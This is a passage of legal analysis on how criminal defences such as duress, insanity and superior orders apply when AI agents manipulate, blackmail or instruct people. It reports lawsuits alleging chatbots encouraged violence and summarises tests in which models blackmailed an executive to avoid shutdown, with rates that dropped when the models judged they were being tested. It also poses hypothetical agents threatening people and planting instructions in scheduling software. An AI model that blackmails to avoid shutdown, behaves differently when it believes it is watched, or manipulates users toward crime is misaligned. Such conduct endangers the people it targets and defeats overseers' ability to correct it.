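A person may use reasonable force to defend himself or others. If he is wrong about the danger, English courts judge him on the facts as he honestly believed them to be. Under section 76 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, the belief need not be reasonable, although the more unreasonable it is, the less likely a jury is to accept that he held it. The force must still be reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be.

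Most American states require the belief itself to be reasonable. New York's highest court confirmed this in *People v Goetz* (1986), in which a man who had shot four teenagers on the subway said he thought they were about to rob him. If a defendant's only evidence of danger came from a chatbot, an English jury that believed him might acquit him, but a jury in most American states would also have to decide whether a reasonable person would have relied on the chatbot without checking.

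When the false belief is a symptom of illness, both systems tend to treat the case as one of insanity. In *R v Oye* (2013), a man attacked police officers because he thought they were agents of evil spirits. The Court of Appeal refused to take his delusions into account in deciding how much force was reasonable, and it replaced his convictions with a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. In California, a person who kills in the honest but unreasonable belief that they must defend themselves is normally guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. The state's supreme court held in *People v Elmore* (2014) that a purely delusional belief does not qualify, and that the defendant must plead insanity.

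The judges who set out the M'Naghten test also said that a person who had a delusion on one subject but was otherwise sane should be judged as if the delusion were true. He would go free if he killed because he imagined that someone was about to kill him, but not if he killed in revenge for an imagined wrong. This rule is harsh on people whose illness affects more than one belief, but it is useful for comparing recent cases. Chail wanted revenge, so he would have had no defence even if everything he believed had been true.

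Stein-Erik Soelberg might have had a defence, but no criminal court will decide, because he killed himself after killing his mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports his estate's allegation that ChatGPT persuaded him his mother was trying to kill him. If he had survived and a jury had accepted this, that belief could have supported a defence, but only if he also thought an attack was imminent. Believing that she had tried to poison him earlier would not have been enough.

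Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father blames Google's chatbot Gemini for the death and is suing the company. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports the family's claims, none of which has been proved. The family says Gemini began by helping Gavalas with writing and shopping and within days was addressing him as a lover. It then allegedly sent him on "missions" to free his "AI wife".

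The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* gives the father's account of one mission. Gavalas drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami airport, carrying knives and tactical gear. He was to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle, the records and any witnesses. No truck came. At some point he asked Gemini whether this was a very realistic role-playing game, and it allegedly dismissed the question as a sign of dissociation.

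Google told CBS News that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that on 15 May Google asked the federal court in San Jose to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a proper subject for product liability claims. A search in October 2026 found no ruling on that motion.

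If a truck had arrived and Gavalas had killed the driver, mistaken self-defence would not have helped him. An AI is not a person he could lawfully defend by force, and even someone rescuing a real captive may not kill witnesses to avoid being caught. He would have needed an insanity defence, which in Florida the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The prosecution would have relied on his question about role play, because it suggests he could still doubt the story. Google's point that Gemini said it was an AI would have been less damaging, because Gavalas allegedly believed it was a *conscious* AI, so the reminder would not have contradicted his delusion.

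### The brainwashing defence

Patty Hearst's lawyers tried a more ambitious defence. In February 1974 the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small armed revolutionary group, kidnapped Hearst, a 19-year-old newspaper heiress, from her flat in Berkeley, California. She said the group kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks, threatened to kill her and sexually assaulted her. Two months after the kidnapping she carried a gun in the group's robbery of a San Francisco bank, and she announced in a recorded message that she had joined them.

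At Patty Hearst's trial for bank robbery in 1976, the judge let the jury consider duress, which covered any fear for her life during the robbery. Her psychiatric experts went further and compared her to prisoners of war whose captors had changed their beliefs. Prosecutors replied with evidence that a month after the robbery, while alone in a van, she had fired a gun to help two members of the group that kidnapped her escape from a shop. The jury convicted her. She served about 22 months of a seven-year sentence before President Carter commuted it, and President Clinton later pardoned her.

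Richard Delgado, an American law professor, proposed a separate defence for victims of coercive persuasion in a 1978 article in the *Minnesota Law Review*. He accepted that such a victim may know exactly what she is doing and want to do it, so she has a guilty mind in the ordinary sense. But he argued that the guilty mind is not really hers, because her captors implanted it for their own purposes, and that a court should blame them for it. In his view, duress does not fit because a captive whose beliefs have changed no longer acts out of fear, and she may have no mental illness to support an insanity defence.

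Joshua Dressler replied in the same journal the following year that criminal courts ask whether the defendant had the required state of mind and a fair chance to choose differently, not where her desires came from. If a court excused Hearst because other people had shaped her values, it would struggle to convict a man whose violent father had shaped his. Delgado gave this objection some force in 1985 by asking in another article whether criminal law should recognise a defence of severe social deprivation.

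American courts have not adopted Delgado's defence. In *United States v Fishman* (1990), a federal judge in California excluded expert evidence that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed a man accused of fraud. He found that scientists did not generally accept the theory that people could be brainwashed without physical force or threats. That ruling would be a serious problem for Eli, whose companion could not physically confine him. A Virginia jury convicted Lee Boyd Malvo, the teenager who took part in the Washington sniper killings of 2002, despite evidence that his older accomplice had indoctrinated him. But the jury spared Malvo the death penalty, so such evidence may count for more at sentencing.

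Delgado's theory also fits an AI badly because he wanted to move the guilty mind from the captive to the captors, and no court could attribute one to Eli's AI companion. If nobody had told the companion to recruit Eli, acquitting him would leave no one with a guilty mind. That alone is not a reason to convict him, but the theory loses much of its appeal.

### Whether manipulation differs from a bad upbringing

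Philosophers have spent decades on the question that divided Delgado and Dressler. Derk Pereboom's best-known argument uses four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists alter Plum's brain by remote control shortly before the killing, so that he reasons more selfishly than he otherwise would. In the second, they programme him at the start of his life to reason that way. In the third, his family and community train him into it during childhood. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

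In every version, Plum acts on his own desires, nobody forces him, and he could respond to some reasons for not killing. Most people feel that he is not to blame in the first version. Pereboom argues that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make him blameworthy, so he is not to blame in the last version either. On this argument, if determinism is true, nobody is to blame for what they do.

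In Alfred Mele's simpler story, a goddess who can predict the whole future of a deterministic universe creates a fertilised egg so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular act 30 years later. If Ernie is not responsible for that act, it is hard to see why anyone else in such a universe would be responsible for anything. Mele does not endorse the conclusion that no one in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

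John Martin Fischer replies that the goddess makes no difference to Ernie's responsibility. Ernie's parents could have conceived the same egg by chance, and he would have lived the same life with the same abilities. Fischer holds that a person is responsible for an action if the way he decided on it is his own and responds to reasons. He thinks manipulation of Plum's kind may make someone less blameworthy without removing his responsibility. Michael McKenna goes further and argues that if Plum meets every ordinary condition for responsibility, we should accept that he may be responsible even in the first version.

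Pereboom's argument gives Eli no special defence, because it would equally excuse Finn, who only wanted the money. Pereboom thinks the state may still detain people who are dangerous, for much the same reason that it may quarantine the sick. Eli needs a reason to treat deliberate manipulation differently from a bad upbringing.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argue that a manipulator can be the true causal source of an act because he would have brought it about even if circumstances had been different. This fits some recruiting agents well. If Eli had ignored a romantic appeal, the agent might have tried pity, then jealousy. A neglectful father does not keep changing how he treats his son until the son burns down a particular building. This difference between a manipulator and a bad upbringing is a good reason to blame a human manipulator heavily. But it concerns what the manipulator would have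 done, not how much self-control the manipulated person had. A boy with a terrible father may have less self-control at 20 than a man who was manipulated by a chatbot for a month, even though nobody planned the boy's crimes.

Another of Mele's ideas is more helpful to the defence. He imagines a kind woman whom brainwashers turn into a would-be killer overnight, and he denies that she is responsible for acting on her new values, because the process bypassed her ability to examine and reject them. A companion chatbot mostly works through conversation, which lets the user object. But it can also praise users every time they agree and talk to them at four in the morning when they haven't slept, and not all of that is reasoning. On Mele's view, a court would want to know how quickly Eli changed and whether he ever argued back.

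Fischer's test is closer to what courts already do. If Eli would have put the matches away on seeing a light in the guard's office, he was still responding to reasons. Chail was psychotic and in love with a program, yet he stopped when he remembered a reason to live, which suggests how much of the ability to respond to reasons can survive.

### What experiments on AI persuasion can prove

Eli's lawyers might call an expert to say that AI is extraordinarily persuasive, and the expert would have good evidence. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. Training and instructions aimed at persuasion made the models much more persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive set-up would shift opinion by about 16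 points on a 100-point scale. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Some participants first read advice, written by either a person or a language model, that encouraged honesty or lying. Advice to lie increased lying about equally whether a person or a model had written it, while advice to be honest had no measurable effect. Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference. Eli's knowledge that his companion was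 a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence on him.

None of this proves that he lacked control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people out of 1,000 would give to a charity without persuasion, and that 300 give after talking to an AI. If the AI put nobody off giving, it made the difference for 200 of the 300 donors, so there is a two-in-three chance that any one of them gave because of it. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the 200 were unable to refuse, and the other 700 heard the same pitch and gave nothing. The experiment measures whether the AI changed what people did, whereas an excuse depends on whether a particular person could have done otherwise, or at least whether an illness seriously impaired his judgment or self-control.

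The die-rolling experiment is a good way to study advice, but it also cannot show whether a particular person gave in to it. The rolls were private, so the researchers could tell that a group had reported too many high numbers but not which members had lied.

The prosecution should not rely too heavily on these studies either. Their participants were mostly ordinary volunteers who read one piece of advice or had a short conversation. No study has randomly assigned lonely people to spend months with a companion that tries to get them to commit arson, and such a study would be unethical. The effect on someone like Eli could be far larger than the averages suggest. To assess it, a court would need his messages, a psychiatrist's assessment and evidence from people who knew him before and after he met the companion.

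### Eli's defence

On the facts given, Eli has no defence. He was devoted to his companion and knew it was a chatbot, and nothing suggests he was mentally ill or thought the fire was lawful. A jury should convict him of arson even if it is sure he would not have set the fire without the companion.

The outcome could be different if the companion had told Eli that the warehouse's owner wanted it burned down for the insurance money. Under section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, a person has a lawful excuse if he honestly believes that someone entitled to consent to the damage has done so, even if the belief is unreasonable. In *R v Denton* (1981), the Court of Appeal quashed the arson conviction of a man who had burned his employer's cotton mill because he thought the employer wanted to make a fraudulent insurance claim. Eli could rely on the same rule, although he might still be guilty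 of helping with a fraud. The rule would not protect him from the more serious charge of committing arson while intending to endanger life or being reckless about endangering it.

If the companion had said that the rival firm was about to delete it, Eli could not claim to have been defending a person. The 1971 Act allows people to damage property to protect other property, but it defines property as tangible. So Eli could at most claim to have been protecting the computer the companion ran on, and only if he believed that the computer was in immediate danger and that burning down a warehouse was a reasonable way to save it.

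He would have a better argument if the chatbot had convinced him that the building held poison gas that terrorists would release at dawn. An English jury would have to consider whether he honestly believed this and whether setting the fire would have been a reasonable response if it were true. The prosecutor's best question would be why he didn't phone the police. In most American states he would also have to explain why it was reasonable to believe the chatbot.

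Finally, Eli might have been psychotic. If he was too ill to know that setting the fire was wrong, he is entitled to an insanity verdict, even if the companion encouraged every step. If he was ill but knew it was wrong, as Chail did when he gave himself up, an English court should convict him of arson and take the illness into account in the sentence. A state that follows the Model Penal Code might still acquit him if, because of the illness, he lacked substantial capacity to stop himself. His lawyers should therefore focus more on his condition when he lit the fire than on how persuasive the chatbot was.

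## Threats, blackmail and desperation

Dev gave the agent a key to the warehouse because the agent had threatened him. If Finn used the key to get in and Dev knew about the fire, the threat can excuse Dev through the defence of duress, but persuasion would not. If Dev did not know about the fire, he may have had no guilty mind and so need no excuse.

Dev still decided to fetch the key after reading the message and thinking about it. But a textbook chapter on the *Model Penal Code* quotes the official commentary, whose drafters thought it "hypocritical" to hold people to a standard that judges could not say they would meet themselves.

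English judges test a defence of duress with two questions from *R v Graham* (1982), which the Crown Prosecution Service sets out in *Defences* (2018). They ask whether the defendant acted because he reasonably believed, from what somebody had said or done, that he had good cause to fear death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness, sharing his characteristics, would have responded in the same way. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, gives a defence to a person who offends because of unlawful force, or the threat of it, against himself or someone else, if a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist.

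### Why exposure and ruin are not enough

In England the threat must be of death or serious injury to the defendant, his immediate family or someone for whom he would reasonably feel responsible. Serious psychological injury does not count. In *R v Dao* (2012), the Court of Appeal said, without having to decide the point, that a threat of false imprisonment probably does not count either. Judges have excluded threats to property since at least 1746, when a court rejected a Jacobite rebel's defence that his lord had threatened to burn his tenants' houses and take their cattle.

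The Code's defence is broader because the force need not be deadly. But it must be force, so neither system excuses someone who offends to keep a secret or avoid bankruptcy. Such pressures can at most add to the effect of a threat of violence. *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law*, a guide on the student website e-lawresources, cites *R v Valderrama-Vega* (1985), where a cocaine smuggler had money troubles and faced death threats and the exposure of his homosexuality. The court held that the jury could consider all the pressures together, although only the death threats could support the defence.

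This rule is hard on some people. Someone might reasonably prefer a broken arm to having intimate pictures sent to her children, and people have killed themselves over such threats. Judges reply that if this kind of pressure counted as a defence, there would be no clear place to draw the line. They could add that a person who gives in to blackmail passes the harm on to a stranger, in this case the owner of the warehouse, which justifies the rule better than any suggestion that exposure is trivial.

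AI models also threatened exposure in the best-known tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the 16-model test that the Law Commission described, gave each model access to a fictional company's email. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

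Later tests found lower rates of blackmail. In a study published in October 2025, Francesca Gomez ran ten models through a similar scenario and found blackmail in about 39% of runs. The rate fell to about 1% when the models could report their concerns to an outside reviewer who was certain to pause the shutdown. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in these tests. But the model often wrote that it was probably in a test, and some misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed its internal representations of that suspicion. In April 2026 Anthropic added that an early, unreleased version of the same model had resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs.

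In these scenarios the models tried to avoid being switched off and did not ask the executive to commit a crime. The tests show that a model can find a secret and use it to make a demand, but they are poor evidence of how often an agent would recruit someone that way. A person recruited through a threat to reveal a secret would have no defence of duress.

### Whether a program can make the threat

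The legal commentary *Duress of circumstances?* (2005) notes that Lord Bingham, in *R v Hasan* (2005), treated threats by human beings as duress and other dangers as necessity. If no human told the agent to threaten Dev, the threat is arguably not of human origin. This should make little difference in England, where courts also recognise duress of circumstances, which covers people who break the law to escape a danger when nobody has ordered them to offend. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) gives the example of a driver who speeds away from a gunman at a traffic light. Duress of circumstances has the same conditions as ordinary duress, so Dev could rely on one or the other.

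Duress of circumstances could also help a few victims of blackmail. If the agent threatened to tell Dev's relatives that he was gay, and he had good reason to think they would kill him for it, he would be in danger of death as well as embarrassment.

The answer is less certain under the Code. Section 2.09 does not specify who must make the threat, but the textbook chapter describes force "by the coercer", and the drafters had people in mind. If the agent says it has hired a man to stab Dev's brother, the stabbing would be an ordinary human crime, and a court should readily call it unlawful force. A threat that the agent will itself tamper with the brother's insulin pump is harder to classify, because an AI cannot break the law.

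Dev could fall back on section 3.02, the "choice of evils" defence, which is not limited to human threats. Unlike duress, however, it requires the harm he avoids to be greater than the harm the law is trying to prevent. His brother's life outweighs an empty warehouse, but not the life of a guard if one is inside.

The agent may also be bluffing. In *R v Safi* (2003), Afghan hijackers who had flown to England said they feared the Taliban, and the trial judge told the jury that the threat had to be real. The Law Gazette's *Defence of duress* reports that the Court of Appeal disagreed, since a defendant's belief in a threat can be enough. The belief must be reasonable, though, and an anonymous message threatening a man's brother could be spam sent to thousands of people. A photograph of the brother at his kitchen window, taken five minutes earlier, is much more convincing, and an agent could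 buy one from somebody like Ana for $25.

### How soon the harm must come

Lord Bingham said in *Hasan* that if the defendant did not expect the threatened harm to follow immediately or almost immediately, there may be little doubt that he could have gone to the police or avoided the crime in some other way. The CPS cites a later case in which the defendant could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years. The judge did not let the jury consider duress, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

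The Code treats the immediacy of the threatened harm as only one of the facts that bear on whether an ordinary person would have given in, not as a separate requirement. In *State v Toscano* (1977), a New Jersey chiropractor helped with an insurance fraud after a man warned him by telephone that he and his wife would have reason to be afraid of the dark. According to LexPlug's *State v. Toscano*, the state's supreme court replaced its requirement of imminent harm with the Code's more flexible test. New York borrowed much of the Code's wording, but *Section 40.00 Duress* of its penal law still requires a threat of "imminent" force.

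An AI agent will often threaten later harm rather than immediate harm, because it has no body and usually has to set a deadline and find someone to carry out the threat. That gives the victim time to call the police, and an English jury will expect him to use it. He may say that the agent was reading his messages and would have known. That is a good answer if the agent had just quoted one of them to him, but he could have borrowed a neighbour's phone. He may also say that the police cannot arrest a program. They can protect the people it threatens, however, and English courts expect people to seek protection from human gangs even though arresting one member rarely ends the danger.

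### People whom the defence leaves out

An agent that can contact thousands of people will probably have the most success threatening those who frighten easily, but they may be the least likely to have a defence of duress. In *R v Bowen* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a jury considering duress may take account of the defendant's age, sex, pregnancy, serious disability or recognised psychiatric condition. It may not take account of low intelligence, or of a tendency to give in to pressure unless that tendency results from such a condition.

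People who willingly got involved with criminals can also lose the defence of duress. The defendant in the House of Lords case *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005) had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He told her about a safe in a client's house while her boyfriend, Sullivan, who had a reputation for violence, was listening. Hasan said that Sullivan later threatened his family and sent him to rob the safe with an armed man. The jury convicted Hasan, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the Lords restored it. They held that a defendant who willingly associates with criminals loses the defence if he foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, the risk of threats of violence, even if he did not foresee what crime they would make him commit.

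Suppose Ben had carried three parcels that he strongly suspected contained drugs, and the agent then threatened to have him shot unless he carried a fourth. If he thought the client was a human dealer, he would probably lose the defence of duress in England. If he knew it was an AI, he could argue that he was not associating with any criminal. A court should reject that argument if he knew the agent was organising crimes, because he took the same risk either way. Under the Code he would lose the defence only if he recklessly put himself where threats were probable, or if negligence is enough for the offence charged. The defence is therefore easier to lose in England, where he might lose it because he *ought* to have seen the danger.

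Dev never worked for the agent. If he once sent the private pictures to a lover, he was trusting, but that did not involve him in crime.

### Who has to prove duress

In England, once there is some evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. American federal courts put the burden on the defendant. In *Dixon v United States* (2006), Keshia Dixon had lied to buy guns while she was facing criminal charges, and said that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters. The Supreme Court held that she had to show that she had more likely than not acted under duress, because her fear did not contradict the prosecution's case that she knew what she was doing. If a jury thought there was a 40% chance that a defendant had acted under duress, it should acquit in England and convict in a federal court.

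Threats from an AI usually leave a written record, which helps honest defendants who would otherwise have only their own word. But a burglar could tell an agent to send him threats the night before a burglary. Investigators would need the agent's instructions as well as its messages, since real and staged threats might look equally frightening.

### Killing under duress

English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder. In *R v Howe* (1987), two young men, Howe and Bannister, took part in two killings on the orders of an older man, Murray. E-lawresources' *R v Howe & Bannister* recounts that they kicked and punched the first victim before someone else strangled him, and strangled the second victim themselves the next night. They said Murray had threatened them with similar treatment. The House of Lords held that neither a principal offender nor an accessory to murder could rely on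 duress. Lord Hailsham reasoned that the victim's life is worth no less than the killer's, so the killer cannot claim to have chosen the lesser evil.

In *R v Gotts* (1992), the Lords extended the bar on duress to attempted murder by three to two. The defendant, aged 16, had stabbed his mother because his father threatened to shoot him if he didn't. Lord Keith, who dissented, preferred to leave the question to Parliament. The rule has odd results. If the boy had meant only to injure his mother seriously, he could have relied on duress if she survived but not if she died of the wound. Duress is also available to someone who conspires to murder, but not to someone who attempts it.

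In 2006 the Law Commission recommended that duress should be a full defence to murder if the threat was of death or life-threatening harm. The defendant would have had to prove it, partly because duress is easy to invent and hard to disprove. The commission thought that someone who kills to save an innocent life has a better claim to an excuse than someone who kills because of provocation, which already reduced murder to manslaughter. *The Paradox of Disallowing Duress as a Defence to Murder* (Arenson, 2014) makes a similar comparison.

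The academic critics mostly disagreed about how far the reform should go. Jonathan Rogers objected that the killer should not be the one to decide whose life is worth more, and thought a conviction for a lesser degree of murder would be right. William Wilson wanted a separate offence, so that the killer would avoid the label of murderer and the mandatory life sentence. Andrew Ashworth objected to convicting people because they could not prove their innocence.

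An excuse does not depend on the act being right, so a defendant can be excused even though, as Lord Hailsham argued, killing an innocent person to save oneself is wrong. If nearly everyone would have given in to the threat, it is hard to see what the defendant did to deserve a life sentence. The bar is hardest to defend for an accessory who gave minor help, such as someone forced to drive at gunpoint. According to the Australian Attorney-General's Department, the committee that drafted Australia's model criminal code found no principled reason to treat murder differently, since the defendant's response to the threat must be reasonable in any case.

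In England, duress is still no defence to murder (*Howe*) or attempted murder (*Gotts*). The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) schedules a consultation on defences for summer 2027 and a final report for 2028. The Model Penal Code does not exclude murder from the defence, but many American states do, and New Jersey allows duress only to reduce murder to manslaughter.

### Poverty and trafficking

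An agent may not need threats to recruit someone who is behind with the rent. Poverty is not a defence in either country, because judges fear that they could never say how poor a thief had to be. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), the Court of Appeal rejected a necessity defence from homeless families who had moved into empty council houses. Debt is not a defence either, even when the creditor is violent. In *R v Cole* (1994), a man robbed building societies because a loan shark had threatened him and his girlfriend. He had no defence, because the loan shark had demanded money without telling him to commit robbery. If an agent demanded $5,000 from Dev and left him to find it, he would likewise have no defence if he stole to get it.

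*United States v Contento-Pachon* (1984) shows the difference between desperation and duress. Contento-Pachon was a taxi driver in Bogotá. A man called Jorge offered him work as a private driver, then asked him to swallow balloons of cocaine and fly to the United States. When Contento-Pachon refused, Jorge, who had found out about his family, said his wife and three-year-old child would die. Customs officers in Los Angeles caught him with 129 balloons in his stomach. The trial judge kept his evidence of duress from the jury, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the jury should have heard it. Jorge's men had been watching him, and he believed the local police were corrupt. He would have had no defence of duress if he had taken the cocaine because he needed the money.

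Some desperate recruits are victims of trafficking. Under section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, an adult in England or Wales is not guilty of an offence that slavery or trafficking compelled them to commit, if a reasonable person in their situation would have had no realistic alternative. Control through debt or isolation may be enough, even without a threat to kill. Children do not have to prove compulsion. The defence may cover carrying drugs, but Parliament excluded many serious offences, including murder, manslaughter, robbery and arson.

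She may still benefit from the non-punishment principle, under which states should be able to spare trafficking victims punishment for crimes they were compelled to commit. One version is in Article 26 of the Council of Europe's 2005 trafficking convention. In *V.C.L. and A.N. v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had wrongly prosecuted two Vietnamese teenagers who had worked on cannabis farms, because prosecutors had not properly considered whether they were trafficking victims. The principle doesn't give victims immunity, but it applies even to offences that section 45 excludes, so prosecutors should consider it before charging a trafficked person with arson.

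An AI cannot be a trafficker in English law. Section 2 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to "a person" who arranges someone's travel for exploitation, and the definition of a trafficking victim depends on conduct that amounts to that offence. If an AI agent moved a woman to another city and controlled her through debt, with no human directing it, she would be in the same position as any other victim but might not qualify for the section 45 defence for victims compelled to commit offences. Parliament could correct this by defining victims by what happened to them. In the meantime, prosecutors could choose not to charge her.

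American law is also inconsistent about threats of serious financial or reputational harm. Under the federal forced labour statute, 18 U.S.C. section 1589, such threats can be enough to convict someone who uses them to obtain labour, but they would not give the worker a defence of duress if the labour was criminal.

### Dev's case

If the agent threatened only to publish private pictures, Dev has no defence of duress, and an English court should convict him as an accessory to the arson. In an American court that requires an accessory to want the crime to succeed, his lawyer should argue that Dev wanted only to keep the pictures private and didn't care whether the warehouse burned. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had promised to delete the pictures only after the fire.

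Suppose instead that at eleven at night the agent sent Dev a photograph of his brother, taken minutes earlier, and said a man outside would stab his brother unless the key was under a certain bin within 20 minutes. The prosecution would ask why Dev didn't phone the police or his brother. But a jury could not be sure that either call would have worked in time, or that an ordinary person would have taken the risk. Courts in England and in states that follow the Code should acquit him of helping with the arson. If he had received the threat on Monday with a deadline of Friday, the English defence would almost certainly fail. A jury applying the Code could still acquit him, but he would have to explain why he told no one for four days.

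In England, Dev can plead duress even though the guard died, because duress is a defence to manslaughter. But he cannot plead it if Finn meant to kill or seriously injure the guard and Dev knew this when he handed over the key. If the agent had written, "The guard must not get out," and Dev had complied, an English court would have to convict him of murder and impose a life sentence, even though he had 20 minutes to save his brother. Under the Code, a jury could still acquit him.

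In many American states, a death during an arson can be murder even if nobody intended it. California's supreme court held in *People v Anderson* (2002) that duress cannot excuse murder but can excuse the underlying crime, here the arson. If duress excused the arson, Dev could not be guilty of murder on the basis that someone died during it.

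## Instructions from software at work

Cara switched off the warehouse alarm on an instruction from the scheduling software. She followed the schedule because that was her job, and the agent had not paid, charmed or threatened her. People who commit crimes at work often say they were following instructions. The law occasionally accepts this as a defence from soldiers, but almost never from anyone else.

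### The defence of superior orders

A soldier who commits a crime because a commander told him to may plead superior orders. The Allies ruled out this defence in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War. An order could earn the defendant a lighter sentence but could not free him from responsibility (Patel 2008, *Superior Orders and Detainee Abuse in Iraq*). In a later trial of SS officers who had led mass shootings, the Nuernberg Military Tribunal held that a subordinate cannot claim ignorance if the order was obviously beyond his superior's authority. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission restated the charter's rule but applied it only where the defendant had a real moral choice.

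Article 33 of the *Rome Statute* allows a defence of following orders only if the defendant had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and if the order was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The International Criminal Court first considered the article in 2024, when it convicted Al Hassan, a member of an Islamist police force in Timbuktu. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the judges dealt with it in three pages.

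American soldiers have a similar defence unless they knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, said he had orders to kill the villagers. A military appeal court upheld his murder conviction in 1973 because such a person would have known that killing unresisting prisoners was illegal. Patel writes that American defendants have to prove the defence. However, in a case about a soldier who had used a dog on a detainee, the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) said that prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

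Soldiers get this special treatment because they can go to prison for refusing. In Britain the maximum sentence for disobeying a lawful command is ten years. The Court Martial Appeal Court's *Sean Kevin Canning v The Crown* (2022) quotes an army writer of 1875 who thought that a soldier's hesitation could itself be a crime. Even so, a British soldier has no defence of superior orders as such. According to Patel, an order can only help him show something else, such as duress, a mistake of fact or the lack of a guilty mind.

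### Why an employee has no such defence

Cara might lose her job if she ignored the schedule, but nobody could imprison her for it. Section 2.10 of the Model Penal Code excuses people who carry out an order they do not know to be unlawful, but it applies only to the armed services.

Government employees have tried to claim a broader defence. In 1983 the Australian Secret Intelligence Service had officers stage a mock hostage rescue at a Melbourne hotel, and the police suspected them of committing crimes there. In the resulting case, *A v Hayden*, Chief Justice Gibbs wrote that a superior officer's orders do not excuse an offender. The Privy Council adopted his statement in *Yip Chiu-cheung*, the heroin case, and held that it applied in England and Hong Kong too. The undercover officer's superiors had approved his plan, but they had no power to make it lawful. If a government cannot permit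 its own agents to break the criminal law without legislation, a warehouse company cannot permit its staff to do so.

An instruction can still be good evidence of what somebody wants done. *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion* (Vallini, 2026) distinguishes orders that guide people from orders that coerce them, and links orders to mistakes and duress. The paper is about international crimes, but the distinction is also useful in a warehouse. Cara's schedule guided her, because she took it to mean that somebody wanted the alarm off and had no particular reason to doubt it.

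If Cara thought a technician was about to test the sensors, she made a mistake of fact and did not know she was helping a burglar or an arsonist. If she knew about the fire but thought her employer could make it legal to burn down a building with a guard inside, she made a mistake of law, which would not help her. A mistake about who sent the instruction can also count as a mistake of fact. An employer is entitled to have its own alarm switched off, so if Cara believed the instruction came from her employer, she believed she was doing something lawful.

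American courts have occasionally gone further for people who trusted an official. In *United States v Barker* (1976), two men had broken into the office of a psychiatrist who treated Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. They acted for E. Howard Hunt, who worked at the White House, and believed he had authority to order the break-in. A federal appeals court overturned their convictions, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons and the third dissented. The decision gives little support to someone who relied on a private employer, and even less to someone who relied on a program.

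### Whose instruction it was

Software cannot be a "superior" under Article 33, because it holds no office and has no legal personality. The 1946 British military manual, which the judges quote in *Canning*, required the superior to give a command personally.

However, a company can make offers and give instructions through a machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning treated an automatic ticket machine at a car park as making the owner's offer to each driver. In the same way, if an employer installs a scheduling system and tells the staff to follow it, the tasks on the schedule are the employer's instructions, even if no manager has read them. JURIST points out that a generative system can produce an instruction that the person who deployed it never wrote or reviewed and could not have predicted. This is relevant to whether the employer is to blame for the instruction,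 but it makes no difference to an employee, who sees the same screen either way.

In the warehouse case, an agent working for a rival company put the instruction into the schedule. Cara reasonably believed it came from her employer and obeyed it, much as a clerk might obey a forged memo.

### Management by algorithm

Employers and online platforms use software to assign work, monitor it and assess the people who do it, a practice called algorithmic management. A ride-hailing app may offer a driver a job, set the fare and suggest the route. It records whether he accepted and how the passenger rated him, and may close his account if his scores fall. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, and JURIST attributes the ruling largely to how tightly Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app.

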